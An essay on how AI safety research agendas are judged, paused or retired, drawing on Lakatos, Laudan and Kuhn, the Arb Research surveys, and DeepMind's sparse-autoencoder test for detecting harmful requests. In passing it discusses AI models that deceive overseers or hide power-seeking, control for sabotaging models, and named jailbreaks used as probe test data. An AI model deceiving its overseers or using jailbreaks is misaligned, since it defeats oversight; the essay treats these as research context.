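# How research communities should retire or retain competing AI safety agendas

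## What an AI safety agenda is, and what it means to retire one

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large unintended harm. Researchers agree on that aim but little else. Some study the inner workings of current language models, some develop mathematical theories of hypothetical agents, and others try to make AI systems check one another's answers. Each of these is a research agenda, and the field has dozens. The agendas start from different guesses about what very capable AI will be like, and they compete for the same limited supply of researchers and grants. Philosophers of science have long asked how a field should decide which agendas to keep and which to drop. The question is difficult in AI safety because researchers have no agreed way to tell a failing agenda from an unlucky one.

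*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, defines an agenda as a grouping of many papers and organisations, any of which may belong to several agendas at once. They may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly knit, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on circuits, the small working parts into which researchers try to divide a neural network. Anthropic could close its circuits team with one decision. The survey also counts as an agenda the everyday adjustment of models at every large AI company, which has no centre and which nobody is in a position to close. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), acknowledges that the agenda is an odd unit and that it leaves out exploratory research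 that has no manifesto yet.

### Counting the agendas

The 2025 survey covers about 70 agendas, according to *Methodology*, the page that documents how the team made it. It links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would explain only about 60 of the roughly 500 links added since 2024. The rest presumably comes from a more thorough search, which is the first reason the compilers give for the increase.

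The figure of 70 is also imprecise, because the team split and merged agendas as it went along. The team considers the resulting taxonomy good for only one year. In 2025 it replaced its main division of the field from 2024, between "control" and "understanding", with one between black-box methods, which deal with a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which look inside the model. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, divides the field differently, starting from headings such as value learning and scalable oversight. Its author warns that it probably leans towards the areas the author knows best.

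"Shallow" is a fair description of the method. The compilers are not specialists in most of what they cover. They spent about two hours on each entry, up from one the year before, and used only public sources. They asked ten friends in the field to read the draft, then asked fifty researchers for a quick check of the parts closest to their own work. They say they try to include early-stage work but mostly fail, so the survey favours problems on which somebody can already write a paper. This bias is serious for anyone who wants to know which agendas are still active, because a slow agenda that publishes nothing for a year looks much like an abandoned one. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the survey and also funds several of the agendas in it.

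There are also plain errors, such as those in the entry on AE Studio, a company that prototypes alignment ideas it considers neglected. A reader from the company pointed out that the three works listed had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made these up and nobody had caught it, and could not tell how many other entries had the same fault. According to *Methodology*, the team did use language models to extract details from pages and provisionally sort links, one simple task at a time and under human review. Invented titles cast little doubt on whether an agenda exists, but they make the number of outputs per agenda a rough guide, reliable only for large differences such as forty versus four.

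A large number of outputs also doesn't mean that an agenda is making progress. One commenter urged the compilers not to produce the 2024 edition because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. They published it anyway, with a warning at the top that activity and progress are different things.

### Four agendas

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it has relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each of which is meant to match a concept a person can recognise. According to Arb Research's summary, researchers hope that a sound decomposition would let them find deception and other misbehaviour in the model's internals. The survey lists 44 outputs under this heading for 2025, more than under any other in interpretability.

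Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, goals and decision-making. Its researchers want to establish what it would mean for any agent, on any hardware, to be aligned with human wishes, and which designs cannot work, before anyone has to build one. The survey lists ten outputs from this work.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The agenda rests on a bet that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. If so, people could get trustworthy work from systems they do not trust and cannot check directly. The agenda is small, with six outputs in 2025.

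Iterative alignment is the training that companies already give their models, in which they repeatedly reward good outputs and discourage bad ones. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time "in some sense". Its estimate a year earlier was more than 1,000, so these figures are rough. The 2024 edition labels iterative alignment a "non-agenda", and the compilers had to supply its rationale themselves. On their reading, its practitioners assume that AI will develop smoothly, that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that a model's first attempt to deceive people is unlikely to succeed. Many researchers in the other three agendas doubt at least one of these assumptions.

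### What "retiring" can mean

In the strict sense, people retire an agenda when they stop investing in it because they judge it not worth pursuing further. Agendas are also called dead or abandoned in many other situations, which differ in what it would take to revive the work.

An agenda often seems retired because a person or group has left. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, whose stated goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company dissolved the team in 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a reader asked how the work could still count as live. One of the compilers answered that the flagship team was gone but people elsewhere were continuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

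A team can also deprioritise an agenda by moving most of its effort elsewhere while leaving open the possibility of returning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with sparse autoencoders in 2025. The decision covered only that team's work, and other groups continued to publish on the method.

Agendas also differ in how many funders they depend on. The 2024 edition lists one named funder and $74,000 in announced grants for Simplex, a small group that applies ideas from physics and computation theory to neural networks. For sparse autoencoders, it lists the funder as "everyone, roughly". A single refusal could stop the work at Simplex whatever the merit of its results, while work on sparse autoencoders would stop only if funders across the whole sector changed their minds.

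An agenda can end without anyone deciding to end it, when older researchers move to other topics and nobody teaches newcomers the idea. The first edition of the survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, reported in 2023 that the field had "nearly no ratchet" because researchers had no common knowledge of what others had abandoned and why, or had merely renamed. If its results and open questions are still on record, such an agenda is dormant, and someone can resume it. A revival condition (a finding named in advance that would justify resuming the work) also depends on that record, because researchers need to know which work the finding would revive.

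Finally, a result may refute an agenda, though this is harder than it sounds. An agenda is a bundle of claims, methods and hopes, and when a result refutes one claim, researchers can usually give it up and keep the rest. Suppose an experiment showed that a model can deceive its trainers at the first attempt. That would remove one of the assumptions behind iterative alignment, but the companies would keep training their models. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain when such adjustments are reasonable and when they are evasive by distinguishing progressive from degenerating programmes.

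### Believing a theory and working on it

Only refutation has much to do with whether the ideas in an agenda are true. The other endings concern whether to keep working on them, and a separate standard applies. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means judging it worth working on. He held that a scientist should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may rationally pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total is still lower.

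His example is Galileo's early physics. The rival Aristotelian physics could explain far more of what people observed, and a careful scholar at the time had little reason, given the evidence, to believe Galileo instead. But Galileo's physics had quickly explained several things that Aristotelian physics had trouble explaining, and that was reason enough to work on it.

Whether an AI safety agenda is right and whether it is worth working on are separate judgements. A researcher may expect ordinary training to be enough to make AI systems safe and still work on debate in case it is not. Another may accept that sparse autoencoders find real structure in a network and still stop using them because a tool that needs fewer resources does the same job. It is therefore not enough to argue that an agenda is probably wrong when deciding to retire it, or that it might be right when deciding to keep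 it.

Laudan's standard for pursuit compares rates of progress, which assumes that the rivals work on roughly the same problems. AI safety agendas often work on different ones. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page of the same survey, sorts agendas by which of a list of core difficulties they might help with. Twenty-four address specifying human values, and six address corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown. Counting solved problems would favour whichever agenda had chosen the easier ones, unless someone first settled how much each problem matters.

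### The Graveyard

The Graveyard, a list in every edition of the survey, is the closest thing the field has to an official record of agendas that have ended. In 2025 the compilers moved agendas without public output that year to the bottom of the survey and put those they knew to be inactive in the Graveyard. In most cases they first asked people involved whether the survey had missed anything.

*Appendices to the live agendas* (2023) lists ideas that seem to be dead, but a fair number of them had only changed their names. The list includes debate, with a note that researchers now called it something else, though two years later it was a live entry under its old name. Impact measures, which would penalise an AI system for side effects, are listed with an arrow pointing to "power aversion". The list also includes quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random among their better options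 instead of taking the best one. Mild optimisation, the broader idea behind them, has its own entry in 2025.

By 2024 the list consisted mostly of institutions. It included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that had turned to policy. Some of that team's members continued to work on alignment elsewhere, according to a note, and agent foundations was listed as active again the following year. The list also included David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, although the same edition listed his group at Mila, an institute in Montreal, as active.

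Half of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, is among the 2025 entries in Arb Research's survey. That half includes its work on JEPA, a design for AI systems that learn to predict the world in abstract terms. Another entry, listed with a pointer to related work, is the "science of evals", the attempt to develop sound methods for testing AI models. By this account, the study of how to test well had become less active, even though testing itself had grown so much that the compilers gave it a top-level section in the same edition.

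No entry in the 2023 or 2024 list gives a failed experiment as the reason for its inclusion. That may be partly because the compilers kept their notes short. Even so, a researcher who found a favourite idea in the Graveyard would learn that work on it had stopped or moved, but not whether the idea was any good.

### Why the decision is hard

Other sciences also drop lines of work without tidy refutations. One added difficulty in AI safety is that much of the work is for systems more capable than any that exist. The compilers label many of the agendas with a "target case", a scheme borrowed from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, models reason openly and do not readily deceive. In the worst case, they seek power and hide it well. Iterative alignment suits the optimistic case, while control, which designs ways to get useful work from a model that is trying to sabotage it, is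 meant for the worst case. Success on today's models supports iterative alignment if the optimistic case holds but is weak evidence if it does not, and nobody can say with confidence which case future systems will fit. Researchers fall back on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal, and then disagree about how good the proxies are.

They also disagree about how much time is available. The survey collects statements by leaders of the large AI companies about when AI will fully automate AI research. The dates given include mid-2027, March 2028, and a range from 2028 to 2035. An agenda that needs ten years of mathematics makes little sense if the first date is right, but might just be finished by 2035. Two people who agree on its merits could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to fund it.

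The field also doesn't vote on whether to retire an agenda. A laboratory can close a team and a foundation can refuse a grant, but an agenda spread across several laboratories and foundations will carry on. Even within one company, the power to direct research may be weaker than it looks from outside. The survey quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers will work on what they are going to work on. The survey ends with Abram Demski, who has spent a decade in the field and watched research partners start with a sense of a shared project and slowly drift apart, in the end over matters of taste. He adds that his own circle has recently found common ground again through conversations among colleagues, without anyone telling them to converge.

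## Telling a failing research programme from a slow one

A research programme that has produced little for ten years may be wrong, or it may be right but need a tool that nobody has built yet. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain how scientists can tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his method as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. On a crude version of Popper's view, scientists reject a theory when a test goes against it. Lakatos replied that good scientists often ignore such results and are often right to do so.

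### The hard core and the protective belt

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from its predicted path. One astronomer blames the theory of gravity, another the measurements used in the calculation, and a third an influence that nobody has allowed for. The prediction assumed that the theory was right, that the measurements were accurate and that no influence had been left out, so the observation shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false.

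Scientists have to choose which assumptions to protect, and Lakatos called these the hard core of a programme. For Newton's followers, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt was everything they were prepared to change instead, such as their theory of how the atmosphere bends light. A programme also has a plan for building the belt, called its positive heuristic. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls and later allowed the planets to pull on one another. He knew that the early models were false, so he would have learned nothing new if an astronomer had found that one of them did not match the sky.

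A determined group can protect almost any core in this way, so Lakatos judged a programme by what its adjustments yield. In a progressive programme, each change to the belt predicts something new, and observations occasionally confirm one of these predictions. In a degenerating programme, the changes only explain, after the event, facts discovered by chance or by a rival. He counted an adjustment as ad hoc if it predicted nothing new, if none of its new predictions came true, or if it worked but had no connection with the programme's plan.

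Niels Bohr's early quantum theory of the atom first succeeded and then began to fail. It progressed very quickly after 1913, even though it contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Then physicists applied it to the light that two-atom molecules emit. Their formula used the differences between successive values of m², where m is a whole number, and it did not fit the measurements. They replaced m² with m(m+1), which changed the differences from 1, 3, 5 and so on to 2, 4, 6 and so on. The new formula fitted, but nothing in the theory had led anyone to expect it. Physicists kept adding similar fixes until a rival programme, wave mechanics, explained Bohr's successes and predicted new facts.

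Lakatos thought scientists should eliminate a degenerating programme only if a rival explains what the old programme explained and then goes further. He used "rejection" to mean deciding to stop working on a programme, which is close to retiring an agenda.

### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's favourite example of a case where it was right to be patient with a research programme is William Prout's. In 1815 Prout, a physician, proposed in an anonymous paper that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was a problem, since chemists measured its weight at about 35.5.

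That measurement counts against Prout only if the chlorine was pure. His followers argued that it was not, and they set out to improve purification methods. They had considerable success, but some values still did not fit the hypothesis. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, discouraged by these, declared the hypothesis "without foundations". Another chemist, Jean Charles Marignac, immediately replied that Stas's experiments were exact but that the methods behind them might still be imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but the theories he built on the idea failed.

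Ernest Rutherford's school found the solution after 1910. Atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of about three quarters atoms with weight 35 and one quarter atoms with weight 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. No chemical purification could have separated them. Frederick Soddy, who helped develop the theory, compared the careful measurements of the previous century to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

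Lakatos concluded that there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but the history supports this less than he suggests. He admits in a footnote that his version is a "rational reconstruction" and that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies, giving chlorine a weight of exactly 36. The hypothesis also survived only in an amended form, because atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as the protons that form the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen. Above all, the decisive idea was a by-product of a distant line of research. A chemist who gave up on Prout in 1860 and came back in 1910 would have missed some improvements in purification, but nothing that settled the question. The case therefore shows that it can be a mistake to declare an idea dead, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone should have funded fifty more years of the same work.

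### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made the best-known objection in his chapter of the Lakatos and Musgrave volume. He argued that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standard has practical force only with a time limit. But any limit is open to the same complaint Lakatos had made about hasty rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend called the standard without a limit a "verbal ornament", because nobody knows when to apply it. Prout's hypothesis supports his objection, since any limit shorter than about 95 years would have ended the programme too soon.

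Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science, similarly objected that Lakatos had to supply criteria that scientists could use at the time. Lakatos replied in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that he had supplied them. Scientists can use his criteria to judge a programme's record so far, but not to decide what to do next. A scientist may rationally stay with a losing programme, because it may still recover, as long as she does not deceive herself about the size of the risk. She also may not hide the score, which scientists must keep "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

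A list of what a programme predicted and what then happened is informative at any time, so it is a good answer to the charge that the standard is empty. But anyone who gives this answer also concedes Feyerabend's main point, that the record is never enough to show that a programme should stop.

### What this leaves for a funder

A scientist can put off the decision, but a foundation whose grant ends in June cannot, because failing to decide has the same effect as refusing. Lakatos was stricter with institutions than with individuals. In the same reply he advised journals to reject papers from degenerating programmes and research foundations to refuse them money, which would leave individuals free to carry on at their own expense. That freedom is worth much less to a researcher who needs a salary and a large amount of computing power than it was to a chemist with a private laboratory.

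Lakatos's advice to foundations is also hard to reconcile with what he said about young programmes. A new programme may take a long time to predict anything new, so he wanted scientists to shelter it for a while from a powerful established rival, provided that it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, trailed its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. A foundation would have to decide whether a programme was young and deserved shelter or was degenerating and should get nothing, but Lakatos did not say how long the shelter should last.

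Even so, the score can help non-experts. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes a passage in which Lakatos compared rules of appraisal to a statute book that guides a lay jury, though neither the law nor any ruling under it is infallible. A grants committee is in much the same position as that jury. It can ask what an agenda predicted at the last renewal and which of its assumptions changed only after a prediction failed. *Sins of inquiry*, which uses grant review as an example, treats research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions and bases criticism on breaches of those norms. On that view, a reviewer who didn't know whether a team's theory was true could still object that the team had quietly dropped its original question.

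Feyerabend is right that a research programme's record doesn't determine when to stop funding it. The funder has to base the deadline on its circumstances, such as what two more years would cost and how hard it would be to restart the work later. If the funder announces the deadline at the start, neither side can easily move it once the results are in.

### Rate of progress and other measures of promise

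Laudan's rule gives an answer on any date by comparing agendas' total problem-solving records for acceptance and their rates of progress for pursuit. Suppose that one agenda has solved forty recognised problems in twenty years but only one in the past two, while a new rival has solved six in its first two years. Under Laudan's rule, an engineer should still rely on the first agenda's results, and a new researcher has good reason to join the second. However, the rates depend on the period chosen and on what someone decides to count as one problem. The older agenda averages half a problem a year over the past two years but two a year over all twenty, which is much closer to the newcomer's three.

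Later philosophers have kept Laudan's distinction but looked for better measures of promise. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, distinguishes a theory's success from its pursuit-worthiness, or whether it is worth working on. The distinction matters because scientists who seem to disagree about which theory to choose may mean different things by "choose". *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) treats pursuit-worthiness within an economic framework. The simplest form of economic reasoning is to multiply the chance of success by the value of success and compare the result with the cost. An agenda with a 5% chance of success could then be more worth pursuing than one with a 50% chance if it would solve a much larger problem or cost much less. Nobody has reliable estimates of these quantities for AI safety agendas.

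Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that scientists should judge a proposed experiment by what they would learn from it, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is feasible. His main example is the debate over future particle colliders. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that the experimental context strongly determines which theories are worth pursuing, and describes conditions in which experiment encourages physicists to pursue models they find ugly. If this is right, an agenda can become more or less worth pursuing because someone has built a new instrument or failed to build one, even if the agenda's ideas haven't changed.

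### Where each rule goes wrong

Lakatos's test depends on a programme's record, and a young programme has none. A funder would close nearly all new work by applying the test strictly, and none of it by exempting young programmes generously. Laudan's rule, which compares rates of progress, tends to overrate young agendas. Researchers usually start with the easy problems, so an agenda's early rate of progress exaggerates what will follow. Two or three early results are also too few to show whether an agenda is fast or lucky.

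Lakatos's rule is too lenient on an old, stalled programme that has no rival, since he required a rival before a programme could be eliminated. A field could fund an agenda that predicts nothing indefinitely because nobody has a better idea. Laudan's rule would move people out much sooner. That is usually sensible, but it can be wrong if the agenda has slowed down because only its most important problem is left, or if the trouble is temporary, as it proved to be for neural networks after 1969.

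Both rules work badly for a programme that is waiting for an instrument. Prout's followers in 1890 had a poor record and a low rate of progress, and more chemistry would not have improved either. Fischer's question about feasibility is more useful because it points to the missing instrument. If nobody can build the instrument yet, it makes sense to pause the agenda and record what would justify resuming it.

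Someone could have written a revival condition for Prout's hypothesis quite early. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued that there could not be two kinds of hydrogen, because heavier molecules could be separated from lighter ones, and nobody could do it. He took this as a refutation, but it would have served equally well as a condition for returning to Prout if anyone ever separated the atoms of a single element by weight. Keeping a revival condition takes almost no effort. The approach fails only when nobody can guess what the programme is missing, and in that case nobody can tell the funder what more money would achieve either.

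### Novel predictions about AI systems that do not exist

Lakatos's test needs novel predictions, but many AI safety agendas make their most important predictions about future systems. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* acknowledges that AI development will already have radically transformed any world in which the company's work on catastrophic risk matters, which makes it hard to find concrete work to do today. Predictions about such a world cannot be confirmed within the next grant period.

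An agenda can still earn some credit earlier. Lakatos did not require a novel fact to be completely unknown. Johann Balmer had already found the formula for hydrogen's spectral lines when Bohr derived it, but Bohr's theory connected the lines to the electron's energy, and Lakatos eventually counted that as a new fact. By the same reasoning, an interpretability researcher could get credit for explaining a familiar behaviour of today's models if the explanation also implied something that others could check. A funder would do well to be stricter and ask for written predictions, made before the test, that differ from those of rival agendas.

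The prediction must also depend on the agenda's core. Lakatos discussed the "tacking paradox", in which a theory seems to progress because someone has attached an unrelated but correct hypothesis to it. Debate researchers might correctly forecast that next year's models will be better at mathematics, but this would not be evidence for debate. A relevant forecast would be that judges reach the right answer more often as the debaters become more capable. If judges did worse instead, that would cast doubt on the agenda's central assumption.

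The harder dispute is over how much researchers can learn from current models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that progress with today's models has reassured some researchers. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

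Well-behaved models are evidence against the prediction that serious trouble would have appeared by now, but much weaker evidence against the prediction that it will begin only when a system can reliably deceive its overseers. Good behaviour so far doesn't support that second prediction either. Its defenders face a temptation to raise the level of capability at which they expect failure every time a model passes it safely, which would be adjusting the protective belt after the fact, as Lakatos described. They can avoid this by saying in advance what failure they expect, at what level of capability, and how to measure it.

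It may be too much at present to expect even a confirmed prediction from the mathematics of agent foundations. Lakatos mentioned in passing that one may also value a programme for the mathematics it stimulates, as Newton's stimulated calculus, but he did not say how to weigh theorems against confirmed predictions.

### Is the field "pre-paradigmatic"?

Writers on AI safety borrow from Kuhn more readily than from Lakatos. *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* describes a Kuhnian paradigm as roughly the theories, tools and assumptions that govern progress in a discipline. Once scientists share a paradigm, they can work on the puzzles it supplies, which Kuhn called normal science. Before that, they argue about fundamentals. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by the agent foundations group Dovetail, places both agent foundations and alignment in general at this earlier stage. It says that people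 roughly agree on a cluster of problems but have no agreed concepts, theories or methods for making progress on them. The group therefore frames much of its research as a search for definitions.

Researchers with different expectations about future AI often disagree about what counts as a solved problem. Without shared standards, a low score for an agenda may reflect the scorer's assumptions more than the agenda's merits.

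One objection to calling the whole field pre-paradigmatic is that it already has a paradigm, which some of its members dislike. *What just happened?* traces the rise of what it calls the "pragmatic alignment" paradigm and argues that this paradigm helped the three leading AI companies advance their systems in the name of safety. The account is hostile, but the paradigm it attacks has methods, money and a large workforce. On this reading, people in agent foundations are dissenters from an established approach.

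Another objection is that Kuhn may have been wrong that a single paradigm dominates a mature science. Lakatos thought that one programme had rarely held a monopoly, and then only briefly, and that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress". Feyerabend agreed that rival views have coexisted throughout the history of science. The Alignment Forum discussion of *No one-size-fit-all epistemic strategy* includes a similar complaint, that Kuhn allows a mature science only one paradigm although many advances depended on pluralism. One reader answered that Kuhn lets smaller paradigms coexist under a dominant one, and placed alignment in the earlier period, when paradigms compete. If Lakatos was right, though, we can infer very little about the field's maturity from the existence of seventy agendas.

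The label "pre-paradigmatic" also covers very different kinds of work. It may be fair for agent foundations, where researchers still disagree about what an agent is, but misleading for interpretability, where many researchers study the same models with the same tools and can check one another's results.

Kuhn thought paradigms win their status by solving problems that practitioners already regard as pressing. A funder can therefore ask whether anyone outside an agenda considers its main problem important, and whether those outsiders accept its solution. A theorem could pass this test even before very capable AI exists if it changed how a rival group trained or tested its models. It would not pass if it persuaded only people who already shared its assumptions.

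## Testing an agenda against simpler methods: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its main line of research, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), had failed a test the team had set for it, and that the team was turning to other work. The team had hoped that SAEs would one day help people detect deception in very capable AI. Nobody can test that yet, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the report, used a criterion they could apply immediately. If SAEs will eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods cannot.

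The team wanted an objectively scored task that people outside interpretability cared about. It also wanted a fair comparison with a well-built baseline, meaning a method that is simpler or needs fewer resources, which a new method is judged against. The team would have counted it in SAEs' favour if they had beaten the baseline, or if they had come close while working in a clearly different way.

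### How sparse autoencoders and linear probes work

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. Researchers want to work out from these numbers what the model is representing, but a single number often responds to several unrelated ideas. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Under this hypothesis, the model gives each concept a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list.

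An SAE tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction d. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, plus a constant b:

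x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ... + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity term, which grows as more features become active and is weighted by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the SAE could activate one more feature at strength 2. This would add 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the sparsity term, so it would lower the total loss only if it cut the squared error by more than 0.2.

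Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They hope the directions that give the most compact descriptions are also the ones the model uses. They then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so an SAE can score well on it even if its directions aren't the ones the model uses.

A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A researcher collects activations from two labelled groups of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits one weight to each number in the activation. The weighted sum is the probe's score, and in this example a high score means "harmful". Probes take little compute to train and run, but they need labels, and they detect only the property the researcher labelled.

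SAEs seemed to offer much more. On small models they had found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers soon trained them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. In an early 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The most ambitious hope was a complete list of a model's concepts, each clear enough for a person to understand. An auditor could search this list for dangers nobody had thought to label.

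### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters. Smith and colleagues made this harder than looking for alarming words. They added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They rewrote others to be harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

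They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for out-of-distribution testing. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and used different disguises, so a classifier that had only learned the training disguises would do badly on them. The training data included four jailbreaks, while two others, "evil confidant" and "Pliny", appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. In training, the harmless rewrites asked the model to count words or to ignore one item in a list of instructions, and in the out-of-distribution set they asked it to repeat the text in capitals or suggest synonyms.

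The team expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data, since they learn directly from the labels, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary "dense" probe can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

Smith and colleagues found the opposite. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set.

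The SAEs may have done poorly because they were trained on general text rather than conversations and so lacked features that matter in chat. But when the team trained them further on chat data, this closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also discarded information that linear probes needed to generalise. When the team trained these probes on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the retrained ones.

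Since the dense probe was nearly perfect, SAEs could at best match it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about harder tasks on which dense probes fail. It is still evidence against SAEs, because they did worse in the setting where the team had predicted they would do better.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. While looking at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which improved the data for the dense probes too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. They also doubt that SAEs were necessary for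 finding the flaw, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar errors by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

### Why the team changed its plans

The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It had chosen one task, and SAEs might still be useful for others. It also could not tell why the SAEs had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may instead have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly. Or they may have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones, so that using fewer features gave no protection against the accidental ones. The first explanation suggests a fundamental problem, but the others might be fixable.

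Other groups' results strengthened the case. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found that the SAE probes rarely did better. The exceptions were mainly cases where many of the labels were wrong, or possibly where there was little data. Farrell and colleagues had negative results on unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge), as did Wu and colleagues on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). SAEs had some successes, but where there was a clear baseline for comparison, Smith and colleagues considered most of them niche or contrived. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing task on which they beat simpler methods.

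SAEs also had known flaws. Some features failed to activate on many of the texts they should have responded to. In "feature absorption", a specialised feature takes over part of a more general one, so the general feature fails to activate when it should. The team was pessimistic that researchers could fix all such problems, though it admitted that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from temporary ones.

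The team deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs but kept them as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling model behaviour. It turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but it did not advise everyone to stop. It asked researchers who kept working on SAEs to focus less on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks.

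The team also said it might return to SAEs if it saw a "particularly important and tractable research direction" or significant progress on the core flaws. This condition is loose because the team didn't specify how much progress would be enough or how to measure it. The team had pointed out before the experiment that even a failed test would provide a way to measure future SAEs, so it could have set a stricter condition by promising to reconsider when an SAE probe matched a dense probe on the same 3,850 examples.

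### Whether it was the right test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is an interesting hypothesis but isn't specific to SAEs or even to neural networks. He argued that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of them might generalise no better than a dense one.

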